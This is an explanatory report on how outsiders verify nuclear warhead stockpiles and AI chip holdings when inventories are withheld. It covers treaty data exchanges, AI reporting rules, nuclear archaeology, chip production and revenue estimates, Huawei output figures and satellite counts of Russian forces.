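# Verifying military stockpiles and AI compute holdings when inventories are withheld

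## What stockpile and compute declarations contain, and what is withheld

Arms-control verification means checking what a state says about its weapons against evidence the state does not control. It developed with the treaties through which the United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their nuclear arsenals in 1972. More recently, researchers have proposed similar checks on the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both kinds of check naturally start from a declaration, in which a state or company tells the public, a treaty partner or a regulator what it holds.

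Declarations are often missing or incomplete. *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running tally by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), puts the combined inventory of the nine nuclear-armed states at about 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026. It adds that most of these states provide essentially no information about the size of their stockpiles. For AI chips, nobody could build a world total from declarations.

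### The basic terms

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses both terms in its training material. Checking correctness gives assurance that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared, and checking completeness gives assurance that it has no undeclared material.

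Completeness is much harder to verify than correctness. Suppose an owner lists 1,000 items, 50 of which do not exist. An inspector who asks to see 100 of them, drawn at random, has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one false entry. Now suppose that all 1,000 entries are true, but the owner keeps 50 more items in a building that is not on the list. The inspector can examine every listed item and find nothing wrong, and has to search for the missing ones without an address. An inspector can therefore finish checking correctness, but can only accumulate evidence of completeness. The IAEA's legal authority to check completeness was once disputed. Practice since the early 1990s has settled that the agency has it, though a state still occasionally objects.

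Before either test can begin, the parties have to agree on what counts as one item. The size of the US arsenal, for example, depends on which warheads are counted. Kristensen and colleagues estimate about 1,770 deployed warheads, about 3,700 in the military stockpile (which includes reserves), and about 5,042 when retired warheads awaiting dismantlement are included. Roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled weapons are also in storage. New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty, counted each heavy bomber as carrying one warhead, however many bombs and missiles were ready at its base, so independent estimates of deployed warheads are higher than the treaty's totals.

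There is also the difference between a stock, which is what a holder has on a given day, and a flow, which is what enters or leaves over a period. Simple bookkeeping connects them:

closing stock = opening stock + additions − removals

The US government put its stockpile at 3,750 warheads as of September 2020 and 3,748 as of September 2023. The difference of two is a net figure, so the country could have retired two warheads and added none, or retired 200 and added 198. Conversely, someone with a reliable baseline inventory (the first full count) and a record of every later movement can work out today's stock without seeing it.

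A plain count of chips misleads because one new chip may have the computing capacity of several old ones. Analysts therefore convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Capacity is usually measured in peak 8-bit operations per second. The H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ and Nvidia's later B200 at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, so a B200 counts as roughly 2.3 H100e. A company with 40,000 H100s and 30,000 B200s has 70,000 chips and about 108,000 H100e. The conversion ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which for some work matter as much as arithmetic speed.

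The last term, national technical means, refers to a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it uses without the other side's help. They can help assess warhead numbers as well as count missile silos. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of New START's end, the United States relied on them rather than inspections when it judged that Russia might briefly have exceeded the treaty's warhead limit.

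### Undeclared, confidential and discontinued

Israel declares nothing about its stockpile and neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues rank it as the most opaque of the nine nuclear-armed states. They note that it has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but they estimate that it has about 90, based on the number of its missiles and aircraft and on US intelligence estimates. Without a declaration to check, outsiders can only estimate the size of the stockpile.

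Some declarations go to an inspectorate or a treaty partner but not to the public. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons gives the IAEA an opening inventory of its nuclear material, then reports of each change and periodic balances. The agency keeps these reports confidential, so inspectors can test them in detail while everyone else has to rely on the agency's conclusions. Similarly, under New START, the United States and Russia each received the other's detailed database, including the identifying numbers of individual missiles, but the treaty barred the United States from publishing the Russian one. Outsiders saw only a few aggregate totals.

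The remaining case, in which public declarations stop, has become common. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less transparent and calls the trend worrisome.

### The retreat from nuclear transparency

In March 2021, the UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* raised the stockpile ceiling to 260 warheads, abandoning a plan to lower it from 225 to 180. It also ended public figures for the operational stockpile, deployed warheads and deployed missiles. RUSI's *Going Ballistic* records that Britain had until then publicly limited itself to 120 operational warheads, and each missile submarine to 40 warheads and 8 missiles.

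Britain now declares only a ceiling on its warhead stockpile, which is a weak declaration because "no more than 260" is equally correct at 180, 225 and 260. Later British governments reaffirmed this policy in 2023 and 2025. Kristensen and colleagues keep their estimate at 225 because the planned reduction apparently never took place. Kristensen and Korda point out that outsiders will struggle to confirm any increase.

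The loss of the US-Russian data was more serious, because those two countries hold about 86% of the world's warheads. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It required both to exchange full databases every March and September and to notify each other of changes in between. By early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 such notifications. Russia suspended its participation that February and did not deliver the database due on 30 March. According to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), Washington responded by withholding its own database and, from 1 June, its notifications, except those required by older agreements on missile launches and major exercises. Washington still published its aggregate totals on 15 May. Russia did not, so its last declared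 total dates from September 2022, when it reported 1,549 warheads on 540 delivery systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had in practice stopped providing data three years earlier, and the expiry removed its legal duty to resume. Kristensen and Korda treat the expiry as the end of the treaty as a source of public data. Moscow had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but without verification. The day after the expiry, the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that negotiators from both sides saw a need for new talks as soon as possible. Nine months later, the US, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump,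 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

On 2 March 2026, France also announced that it would stop disclosing the size of its nuclear arsenal, which it had previously put at fewer than 300 warheads. *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes President Emmanuel Macron ordering an increase in warheads and adding, "We will no longer communicate on the figures of our nuclear arsenal". According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Macron said he wanted to end speculation, although withholding a figure usually increases it. France still promises openness about doctrine, organisation and capabilities, and still describes a fleet of four missile submarines and two squadrons of nuclear-capable Rafale aircraft. Analysts can therefore estimate warheads from launcher numbers, but with a wider margin of error than before.

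The United States has been less consistent about disclosing its own stockpile. It published the total from 2010 to 2018, stopped in 2019, resumed in 2021, refused for the next few years and released figures again in 2024. No treaty required it to publish, so it could stop when it changed its mind. A company that announces the size of its new data centre by choice can also stop, so it matters a good deal which AI disclosures the law requires.

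### What AI developers and chip owners must report

The rules so far concern models and their risks much more than chips. In several, the trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the authorities receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to general-purpose models since August 2025 | Notice within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or when the developer knows that it will; on request, a technical file with training compute, training time and energy use | A list of these models, which the European Commission must publish; a summary of training data |
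| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | A safety framework, and a risk report on each of the most capable models | Summaries, in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from a developer's internal use of its models | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | A safety framework |
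| US chip export licensing | In force | Quantity, value and end user for each export that needs a licence | Nothing as a matter of routine |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Would have covered the location and total computing power of large clusters | Nothing as a matter of routine |

The EU Act comes closest of the rules in force to revealing hardware, though only indirectly. If a technical file gives 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days of training, the developer averaged about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the run would have needed about 32,500 H100s. The estimate is about 43,000 at 30% of peak and about 26,000 at 50%. An EU official can therefore estimate the hardware behind one training run, but not what else the developer owns, and the file is confidential. The Code of Practice, which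 developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds detail about models and risk management but does not ask for an inventory of chips.

California's law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not require developers to state how much compute they used, so readers of a required report can infer that the model passed the threshold, but not by how much. New York amended its act to follow California's closely.

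Export licensing records cover transfers of chips, not total holdings. When a sale of advanced chips needs a licence, the US Commerce Department learns how many the seller wants to send to the buyer, but the law generally keeps the application confidential. The licence records how many chips the department approved, though the seller may ship fewer. It may also carry reporting conditions for those chips. Sales between American companies need no export licence, so they don't appear in these records, even though many of the largest clusters are in the United States.

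The only US measure aimed at compute stocks never took full effect. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 told anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre. The order did not specify the numerical precision, so the threshold could mean about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or about 100,000 at 16 bits, where the chip runs half as fast. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

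None of these rules requires a company to report how many AI chips it holds in total, of which types, or at which sites. Nor do they require a register of chips that a company rents from others, stores or resells domestically. European operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment do report energy figures to an EU database, but those figures don't show how many chips a site holds, and the public sees only aggregates. The rules also don't require developers to publish the training compute of each model, and many withhold it.

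The information the law collects is mostly self-reported. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. It describes a stronger arrangement that is still only a proposal. Developers would notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the companies supplying the computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. The authorities would then have two accounts of the same event from parties with different interests, which is more than any of the rules above provide.

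### Why holders keep quiet, and how chips differ from warheads

Deterrence is the reason governments give most readily for withholding figures. The UK government argues that ambiguity complicates a potential aggressor's calculations and reduces the risk that a state seeking a first-strike advantage will use nuclear weapons. Britain keeps as few as one armed submarine at sea, so an attacker who knew its warhead load could roughly estimate how much retaliation to expect. Yet the US State Department justified its May 2023 release by citing strategic stability, the same reason Britain had given for ceasing to publish. The Federation of American Scientists favors disclosure, arguing that planners who lack data will plan for the worst. It calculates that the deployed US and Russian arsenals could both nearly double if each side loaded its missiles and bombers to capacity. The British argument is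 most persuasive for a small force that an attacker might hope to destroy, and much weaker for arsenals of several thousand warheads, where no plausible error in the count would make a first strike safe.

Chip owners have related worries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, which is sharpest where basic facts such as a site's location or capacity could reveal something more sensitive. An address helps a saboteur or a spy. A competitor may be able to infer from a cluster's size what sort of model its owner can train next, and the EU and Californian laws both protect trade secrets for this kind of reason. Some holders withhold information because they are breaking a rule, for example by holding chips they obtained in breach of export controls. These cases look the same to an outsider. Most withheld numbers do not conceal a violation, but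 an outsider who accepts commercial secrecy as a sufficient explanation will miss the ones that do.

In some respects, chips look easier to verify than warheads. The Board points out that large-scale AI development needs conspicuous physical resources, that computing power is measurable, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But a few missing chips are a less clear warning than a missing warhead, which is an emergency for a state because warheads are rare and each one matters. Chips are made in the millions, and an owner of 100,000 who cannot account for 100 is missing 0.1%, which breakdowns or poor record-keeping might explain.

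Governments own their warheads and can declare them if they choose, but most AI chips belong to companies, which a government would first have to compel to report what they have. It can also be unclear who holds a chip. One firm may own it, a second may run the building and a third, perhaps in another country, may rent the computing time, so three honest declarations could count the same chip three times or omit it. Because nearly all AI computing is lawful and civilian, an inspector learns very little from the possession of a chip until its use is known, which is not true of a warhead.

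Compute declarations go out of date faster than warhead declarations. The declared US stockpile changed by only two warheads in three years, so an old baseline can stay useful for a long time. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, and their owners keep buying better ones. If a company doubles its holdings in a year, even a perfect inventory from January lists at most half of what it has in December.

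## Estimating the total from production

When an owner publishes no inventory, outsiders can start from something the owner could not have done without. Every nuclear warhead needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Every leading AI chip needs fast memory and a kind of packaging that few factories supply. An analyst who can estimate how much of the scarce input a producer obtained can then divide:

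maximum number of items = total input obtained ÷ input per item

The result is an upper limit on the number of items made, because the producer may have lost some of the input in processing, used it for something else or stored it.

### From reactor heat to warheads

Reactors make plutonium when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Fission produces both the neutrons and the heat, so a reactor's heat output indicates roughly how much plutonium it made.

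One megawatt-day of heat is 8.64 × 10¹⁰ joules. A single fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so a megawatt-day takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions. If a reactor burns natural uranium and its operators remove the fuel early to get weapons-grade plutonium, roughly 0.84 plutonium atoms remain for each fission, so each megawatt-day yields about 0.9 g of plutonium.

Now take a reactor with a thermal power of 25 megawatts, about the size usually given for North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and run it for 300 days a year:

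25 MW × 300 days × 0.9 g per megawatt-day = 6,750 g

That is nearly 7 kg a year, or roughly one warhead's worth. "Roughly" covers a good deal, though. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacture, while the US Department of Energy has said that 4 kg can be enough. Operating time is uncertain too, since an old reactor may stand idle for months. Over ten years the two uncertainties multiply:

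| Days of operation a year | Plutonium after ten years | Warheads at 8 kg each | Warheads at 6 kg each | Warheads at 4 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 34 kg | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 300 | 68 kg | 8 | 11 | 16 |

The same reactor could therefore have supplied as few as four warheads or as many as sixteen. Better observation can narrow the estimate of how long the reactor operated, but not the estimate of how much plutonium each warhead contains, because that depends on a secret design.

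Researchers have proposed measuring a reactor's output directly by counting antineutrinos, particles that fission products emit as they decay and that no practical shielding can stop. In *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013) calculate that a five-tonne detector 20 metres from the core would register about 5,000 antineutrinos a year for each megawatt of thermal power. A 25-megawatt reactor would give about 125,000, which would keep the random counting error to 0.3%. Other errors are larger, and a working detector at the Rovno power station in the Soviet Union agreed with conventional measurements of reactor power to within 2.5%.

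Christensen and colleagues apply the idea to the North Korean crisis of 1994, when inspectors could not establish how much fuel the country had removed from its reactor in 1989. Nobody had installed an antineutrino detector, so they simulated the measurements. They find that two independent measurements would have given strong evidence of a second core if North Korea had replaced all the fuel. The method requires a state to allow a shipping container of equipment onto the reactor site, so it would help inspectors much more than outsiders.

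### Nuclear archaeology

Nobody outside the producing state took measurements while most of the world's fissile material was being made. In 1993 the American physicist Steve Fetter proposed that inspectors could reconstruct past production from physical evidence at the plants, an approach now known as nuclear archaeology.

For plutonium, the evidence is in the parts of a reactor that remain in place. Operators regularly remove the fuel, and the plutonium with it. But in many production reactors, the fuel sits in channels through large graphite blocks, which slow the neutrons and usually stay for the reactor's whole life. These blocks absorb neutrons from every batch of fuel.

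Graphite contains traces of boron, which has two natural isotopes. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons very readily and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly absorbs them at all. The ratio of the two therefore falls as the reactor runs:

R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ)

Here R₀ is the natural ratio, about 0.25, and R is the ratio in the sample. Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre, and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs them, about 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ cm² for slow neutrons. If a sample has half the natural ratio, then Φ = 0.69 ÷ (3.8 × 10⁻²¹), or about 1.8 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre.

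Inspectors would drill small samples from many places in the core and repeat this calculation for each. Analysts would then use a computer model of the reactor to estimate the exposure between the sampling points and calculate how much plutonium the neighbouring fuel must have produced. In a reactor that has run for decades, the boron-10 may be almost gone, so analysts use isotopes that change more slowly, such as those of titanium.

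This is the best-tested part of nuclear archaeology. Researchers from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tried it on graphite from Trawsfynydd, a civil nuclear power station in Wales, where they could check their results against operating records. An estimate's usefulness depends on the size of the programme as well as the accuracy of the method. A 2% error in a total of 50 kg is 1 kg, much less than a warhead needs. The same error in a total of 100 tonnes is 2 tonnes, enough for 250 to 500 warheads.

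In a reactor without graphite, inspectors need to test another permanent part, such as the metal tubes that hold the fuel in some designs. They can also test the highly radioactive waste left after a reprocessing plant dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium. The isotopes in this waste still reflect how long the fuel was in the reactor and when it came out. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche, 2024) presents a method for working backwards from isotope ratios to the history most likely to have produced them. In tests on 600 simulated samples from three types of reactor, one of them modelled on North Korea's, the method misidentified the reactor type once and was inconclusive once.

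However, the test was easy. Jung and colleagues used the same simplified reactor models to generate the samples and to interpret them, so the test could not expose errors in the models. They also tried separating a mixture of two batches of fuel, but a real waste tank may contain many more. And a sample shows only how each kilogram of fuel was used. To estimate the total plutonium, inspectors would also have to establish how much waste there is and whether they have seen all of it.

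### Enriched uranium

Most of the world's weapons-usable material is uranium, for which nuclear archaeology is much less advanced than for plutonium. In the early 2020s, the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, put the global stock at roughly 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it outside weapons programmes. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) cites the panel's estimate that past production of highly enriched uranium is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way. That amount would be enough for about 5,000 weapons, more than three times the number of strategic warheads that New START let each side deploy. Most of the uncertainty concerns Russia, which, unlike the United States and Britain, has not published a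 history of its production.

An enrichment plant has no equivalent of the graphite block. It separates uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream with less. Fetter proposed measuring a third isotope, uranium-234, in the waste, because its ratio to uranium-235 depends on how far the plant enriched the product. Connick and colleagues accept the principle but point out that inspectors would need extremely precise measurements and all the waste, unmixed. A state could defeat the method by withholding some containers. Two US laboratories looked for a better method in 1993 and found none. A US effort from 2013 produced six ideas based on corrosion inside the equipment, but the corrosion is delicate to handle and varies with temperature and moisture.

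Connick and colleagues propose using the plant's gaskets, which are often made of polytetrafluoroethylene (PTFE), the plastic sold as Teflon. As uranium passes the gaskets in gas form, it emits alpha particles that penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic and break its long molecules. The shorter pieces crystallise more easily, so the damaged plastic releases more heat when it solidifies after melting. Researchers can measure that heat in a very thin slice and compare it with undamaged plastic from deeper in the same gasket, where the alpha particles could not reach.

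Uranium-234 makes the damage a good guide to enrichment. It decays nearly 3,000 times as fast as uranium-235, and enrichment concentrates it as well. In uranium enriched to 93%, it makes up only about 1% of the atoms but accounts for about 97% of the radioactivity. For the plant they modelled, Connick and colleagues expect these results:

| What the plant enriched | Heat released by the gasket material |
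|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 joules per gram |
| Uranium to 5%, as for power-station fuel | 20.5 joules per gram |
| Uranium to 20%, the threshold for highly enriched uranium | 22.9 joules per gram |
| Uranium to 90%, as for weapons | 27.3 joules per gram |

Ten to 20 measurements at each radiation dose were enough to tell all four apart. The estimated sensitivity was better than one weapon's worth of uranium.

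A single gasket can still mislead inspectors, because making a very large amount of uranium enriched to 5% would damage it as much as making a little at 90%. The amount would have to be about 280 times as large, so inspectors could ask where all that fuel had gone. They could also compare gaskets from different stages of the plant.

The researchers irradiated new plastic with a particle accelerator and did not test gaskets from a working plant. Inspectors would need to know the plant's layout to calculate kilograms of uranium from the damage, and a replacement gasket would show damage only from the time since it was fitted. The experiments also relate to centrifuges, but most existing weapons-grade uranium came from gaseous diffusion, an older process that runs at higher pressure. The method might work for those plants, but nobody has shown that it does. For the largest gap in the world's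 fissile-material accounts, the best available evidence is still whatever records a state agrees to open, as South Africa did after giving up its weapons.

### Which chip input is scarce

AI chips come from a handful of factories and were made within the past few years, so their production history is much easier to follow. The difficulty is choosing the right input for the estimate.

A modern AI chip is assembled from separately made parts. A factory etches the processor onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. Another supplier makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. A packaging plant then mounts the dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Most leading AI chips use TSMC's version of this step, called CoWoS.

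Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Phones and other computers took most of the other wafers. Assuming that every advanced wafer went into AI chips would therefore give a ceiling about eight times too high. Packaging gives a much tighter ceiling. Epoch estimates that 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers were available for 2025's chips. If each wafer holds 15 to 30 chips, depending on their size, 600,000 wafers could carry at most 9 to 18 million chips.

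Factories make the processor about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before, so chips shipped in 2025 used processor wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. This lag matters because TSMC's packaging capacity grew quickly, from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later. TSMC does not publish those capacities, and Epoch takes them from trade reports.

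The input that limits chip production also changes. Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, after which TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. By the end of 2025, memory may have been the tighter limit, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. An analyst who kept using packaging capacity to estimate the maximum number of chips would still have had a correct upper bound, but a less and less informative one.

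### From revenue to chips

For most companies, Epoch estimates the number of chips from revenue instead of materials. Publicly traded chip designers have to publish their revenue, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how to convert it into a chip count.

For Nvidia, they start from its published revenue for data-centre computing, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. They subtract a few percent for software and cloud services, divide the rest among chip types using the company's remarks to investors, and divide each share by an estimated average price. The resulting chip count depends heavily on that price. They estimate that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, brought in about $126 billion up to October 2025, excluding versions made for China. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

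Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later announced that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China and 6 million of the newer Blackwell chips. Huang counted each Blackwell chip as two because it contains two dies, so the comparable number is 3 million. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too few. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, but the model's estimate of total computing capacity is about 7% too low because a Blackwell has more than twice the computing capacity of a Hopper.

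That is impressive for an estimate made from company accounts, but the Hopper figure was not an entirely independent prediction, because the researchers took Huang's announcement into account when they estimated chip prices. They later fixed a programming error that had made the count too low. The corrected count exceeded the disclosed number, so they raised their price estimates slightly. The Blackwell figure is probably a better guide to how wrong the method can be.

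Estimates for other companies need more steps. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. Custom chips made up around 65% of that, or $13 billion, of which Google probably accounted for $12 billion. To estimate the price of each chip, You and colleagues add up the cost of its components and allow Broadcom a gross margin of about 60%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. Their typical price estimates range from $4,100 for one recent TPU to $12,000 for its more powerful successor, so $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of the first or 1 million of the second. When they revised their assumptions in January 2026 about which versions Google had been buying and at what margin, their estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their estimate of total computing capacity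 rose by 36%.

Amazon publishes too little about its Trainium chips for this method. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* instead starts from two large sites that hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and estimates that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million altogether by the end of 2025. Epoch AI has the least confidence in this estimate. Across the whole database, the upper end of the 90% range is usually about twice the lower end.

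The five largest designers had shipped a total of roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the combined capacity of these chips at about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The two figures match only because newer chips that are stronger than an H100 happen to offset older and cheaper ones that are weaker.

According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.6 times that of a year earlier. If growth was steady, the world's total had passed 30 million H100e by mid-2026.

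These growth rates depend on the unit. H100e leaves out memory and the links between chips, which often limit performance when chips run AI agents. By a measure that includes both, capacity grew 4.6 times over the same year. Both figures are valid measures of the same sales. A treaty limit written in one unit could become much looser or tighter when measured in the other within a single generation of chips.

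### Huawei and other Chinese producers

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips. It does not publish Ascend revenue that analysts could use in the same way, so they have to estimate the number of chips from the parts used to make them.

The Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory. With 16 gigabytes in each stack, that is eight stacks per chip. It also contains two processor dies. The number of finished chips is therefore:

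output = packaging yield × the smaller of (memory stacks ÷ 8) and (dies ÷ 2)

The packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. Suppose Huawei had 5 million stacks and enough dies to use them all. At eight stacks per chip, it could assemble 625,000 chips. A yield of 80% would leave 500,000 working chips, and a yield of 60% would leave 375,000. A failed package can waste all eight of its stacks.

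Analysts can work out the limit from dies in the same way. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies for companies acting on Huawei's behalf, despite US export controls. Two million dies would be enough to make a million 910Cs before packaging losses. Once those dies run out, Huawei depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose reported yields for comparable chips are below 50%, compared with about 90% at TSMC. Raising yields from 40% to 50% would increase SMIC's output by a quarter without any new machines, and outsiders might not notice.

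In practice, Epoch compares other analysts' figures instead of making this calculation. Those figures differ widely for 2025. The highest comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Bernstein, a brokerage, expected fewer chips and a larger share of the older 910B. Bloomberg reported a figure for the 910C alone, and the US Commerce Department gave only a total. The last two columns of the table below convert these figures into H100e and into the memory that the 910Cs would have required at an 80% packaging yield.

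| Source | 910B | 910C | Capacity in H100e | Memory stacks for the 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 560,000 | 6.5 million |
| You and colleagues | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 | 6.0 million |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 | 3.5 million |
| Bloomberg | no figure | 300,000 | about 230,000 for the 910C | 3.0 million |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of both types | included in the total | 70,000 to 160,000 | 2.0 million at most |

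SemiAnalysis estimates only 15% more chips than Bernstein but more than 40% more capacity, because the two disagree about the mix of chips. Knowing whether Huawei had used 3 million memory stacks or 6 million (last column) would rule out half the estimates in the table. The Commerce Department's figure may be so low because it covers only chips made entirely in China, without Huawei's imported dies and memory, in which case it isn't comparable to the other estimates.

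You et al. reasonably follow SemiAnalysis for the 910C because its work is the most detailed. Their range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e therefore depends heavily on one firm, and Bernstein's estimate falls outside it. A few months earlier, Blablová and Rahman, also writing for Epoch, had reported production of 200,000 Ascends in 2024 and a target of 400,000 for 2025. The newer estimates are about twice as high for both years. Nobody has been able to check either set of figures against a disclosure like Nvidia's.

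Huawei is the only Chinese designer in Epoch's sales total, so the total somewhat understates China's output. Chip specifications are a poor substitute for production data. In 2022 the Chinese company Biren released the BR100, briefly the world's fastest AI chip on paper, but never made it in large numbers.

### From what was produced to what exists

A production total still has to become a stock, and here warheads and chips differ.

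A state may not turn all of its fissile material into weapons. Israel's estimated arsenal, for instance, is smaller than its plutonium would allow. Some plutonium also ends up in waste, and each nuclear test uses up a few kilograms. The rest decays slowly, with plutonium-239 losing only about 0.3% of its atoms in a century. A state could still use material produced in the 1950s, so a gap in the records from then matters as much as one from last year.

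Chips need little further work once they leave the packaging plant, but many are not running. Epoch counts chips when they are delivered, and installation takes time. If it takes three months, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were operating at that point. A shortage of electricity can keep chips in warehouses for longer. An estimate of how much AI a country can run today should leave out uninstalled chips, but anyone worried about a sudden expansion should count them, much as a planner counts warheads in reserve.

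Epoch's total also does not subtract chips that have failed or become too inefficient to be worth their electricity. The error is small for now because capacity has grown quickly. If capacity grows 2.5 times a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of everything ever sold, and those from the latest year make up 60%. If sales leveled off, old chips would become a much larger share, and analysts would need to know how long owners keep them.

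For now, then, an estimate of the world's chips can be no more accurate than its figures for the past year or two. Those figures are best for companies that publish accounts and worst for Huawei, whose output matters most to a government trying to verify China's holdings. Even a perfect production total would not show who owns the chips, so analysts have to trace ownership through shipments and buyers' accounts.

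## Counting from outside: satellites, power and heat

Production totals give no locations. To learn where weapons or chips are, and roughly how many are at each place, outsiders look for the structures that hold them. A long-range missile needs a silo, a submarine or a very large truck. A hundred thousand AI chips need a big building, a heavy power supply and somewhere to release their heat. Analysts can photograph all of these from orbit and then estimate the contents:

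items = number of containers × share filled × items in a full container

Satellite images are good evidence for the number of containers but much weaker evidence for the other two numbers, which account for most of the error.

### Russia's arsenal, launcher by launcher

The best-known public counts of nuclear weapons appear in the Nuclear Notebook, a long-running series in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Staff of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) compile it from official statements, treaty data, outside analysis and commercial satellite images, and check each figure against several sources where they can. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia had about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile in March 2026.

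Submarines show the method most clearly. Russia has 13 that carry ballistic missiles, five of the old Delta IV class and eight of the newer Borei class, with 16 missiles each. A Delta IV's missiles probably hold four warheads apiece, and a Borei's can hold up to six. The researchers assume that one submarine of each class is under repair at any time and that Russia keeps no warheads for it. That leaves four Delta IVs and seven Boreis:

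(4 × 16 × 4) + (7 × 16 × 6) = 928 warheads

However, Russia may have cut the Borei missiles to four warheads each to stay within New START. The 11 submarines would then carry 11 × 16 × 4 = 704 warheads, with the other 224 in storage. The two cases can't be distinguished by satellite, because the missile sits under the same hatch in both.

The estimate for land-based missiles also depends on old declarations. Russia has about 40 SS-18s, its heaviest missile. A video on Russian state media showed that an SS-18 has room for 14 warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues count at most ten, the number Russia declared under an earlier treaty. They think the other four places hold decoys. To count bombers, they compared images of air bases and repair plants throughout 2025 and found about 60 aircraft in active service.

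| Force | Launchers | Warheads assigned | Deployed | In storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 324 missiles | 1,092 | 892 | 200 |
| Submarines | 13, of which about 11 are available | 928 | 704 | 224 |
| Bombers | about 60 | 586 | 200 | 386 |
| Shorter-range weapons | no usable count | 1,794 | none known | 1,794 |
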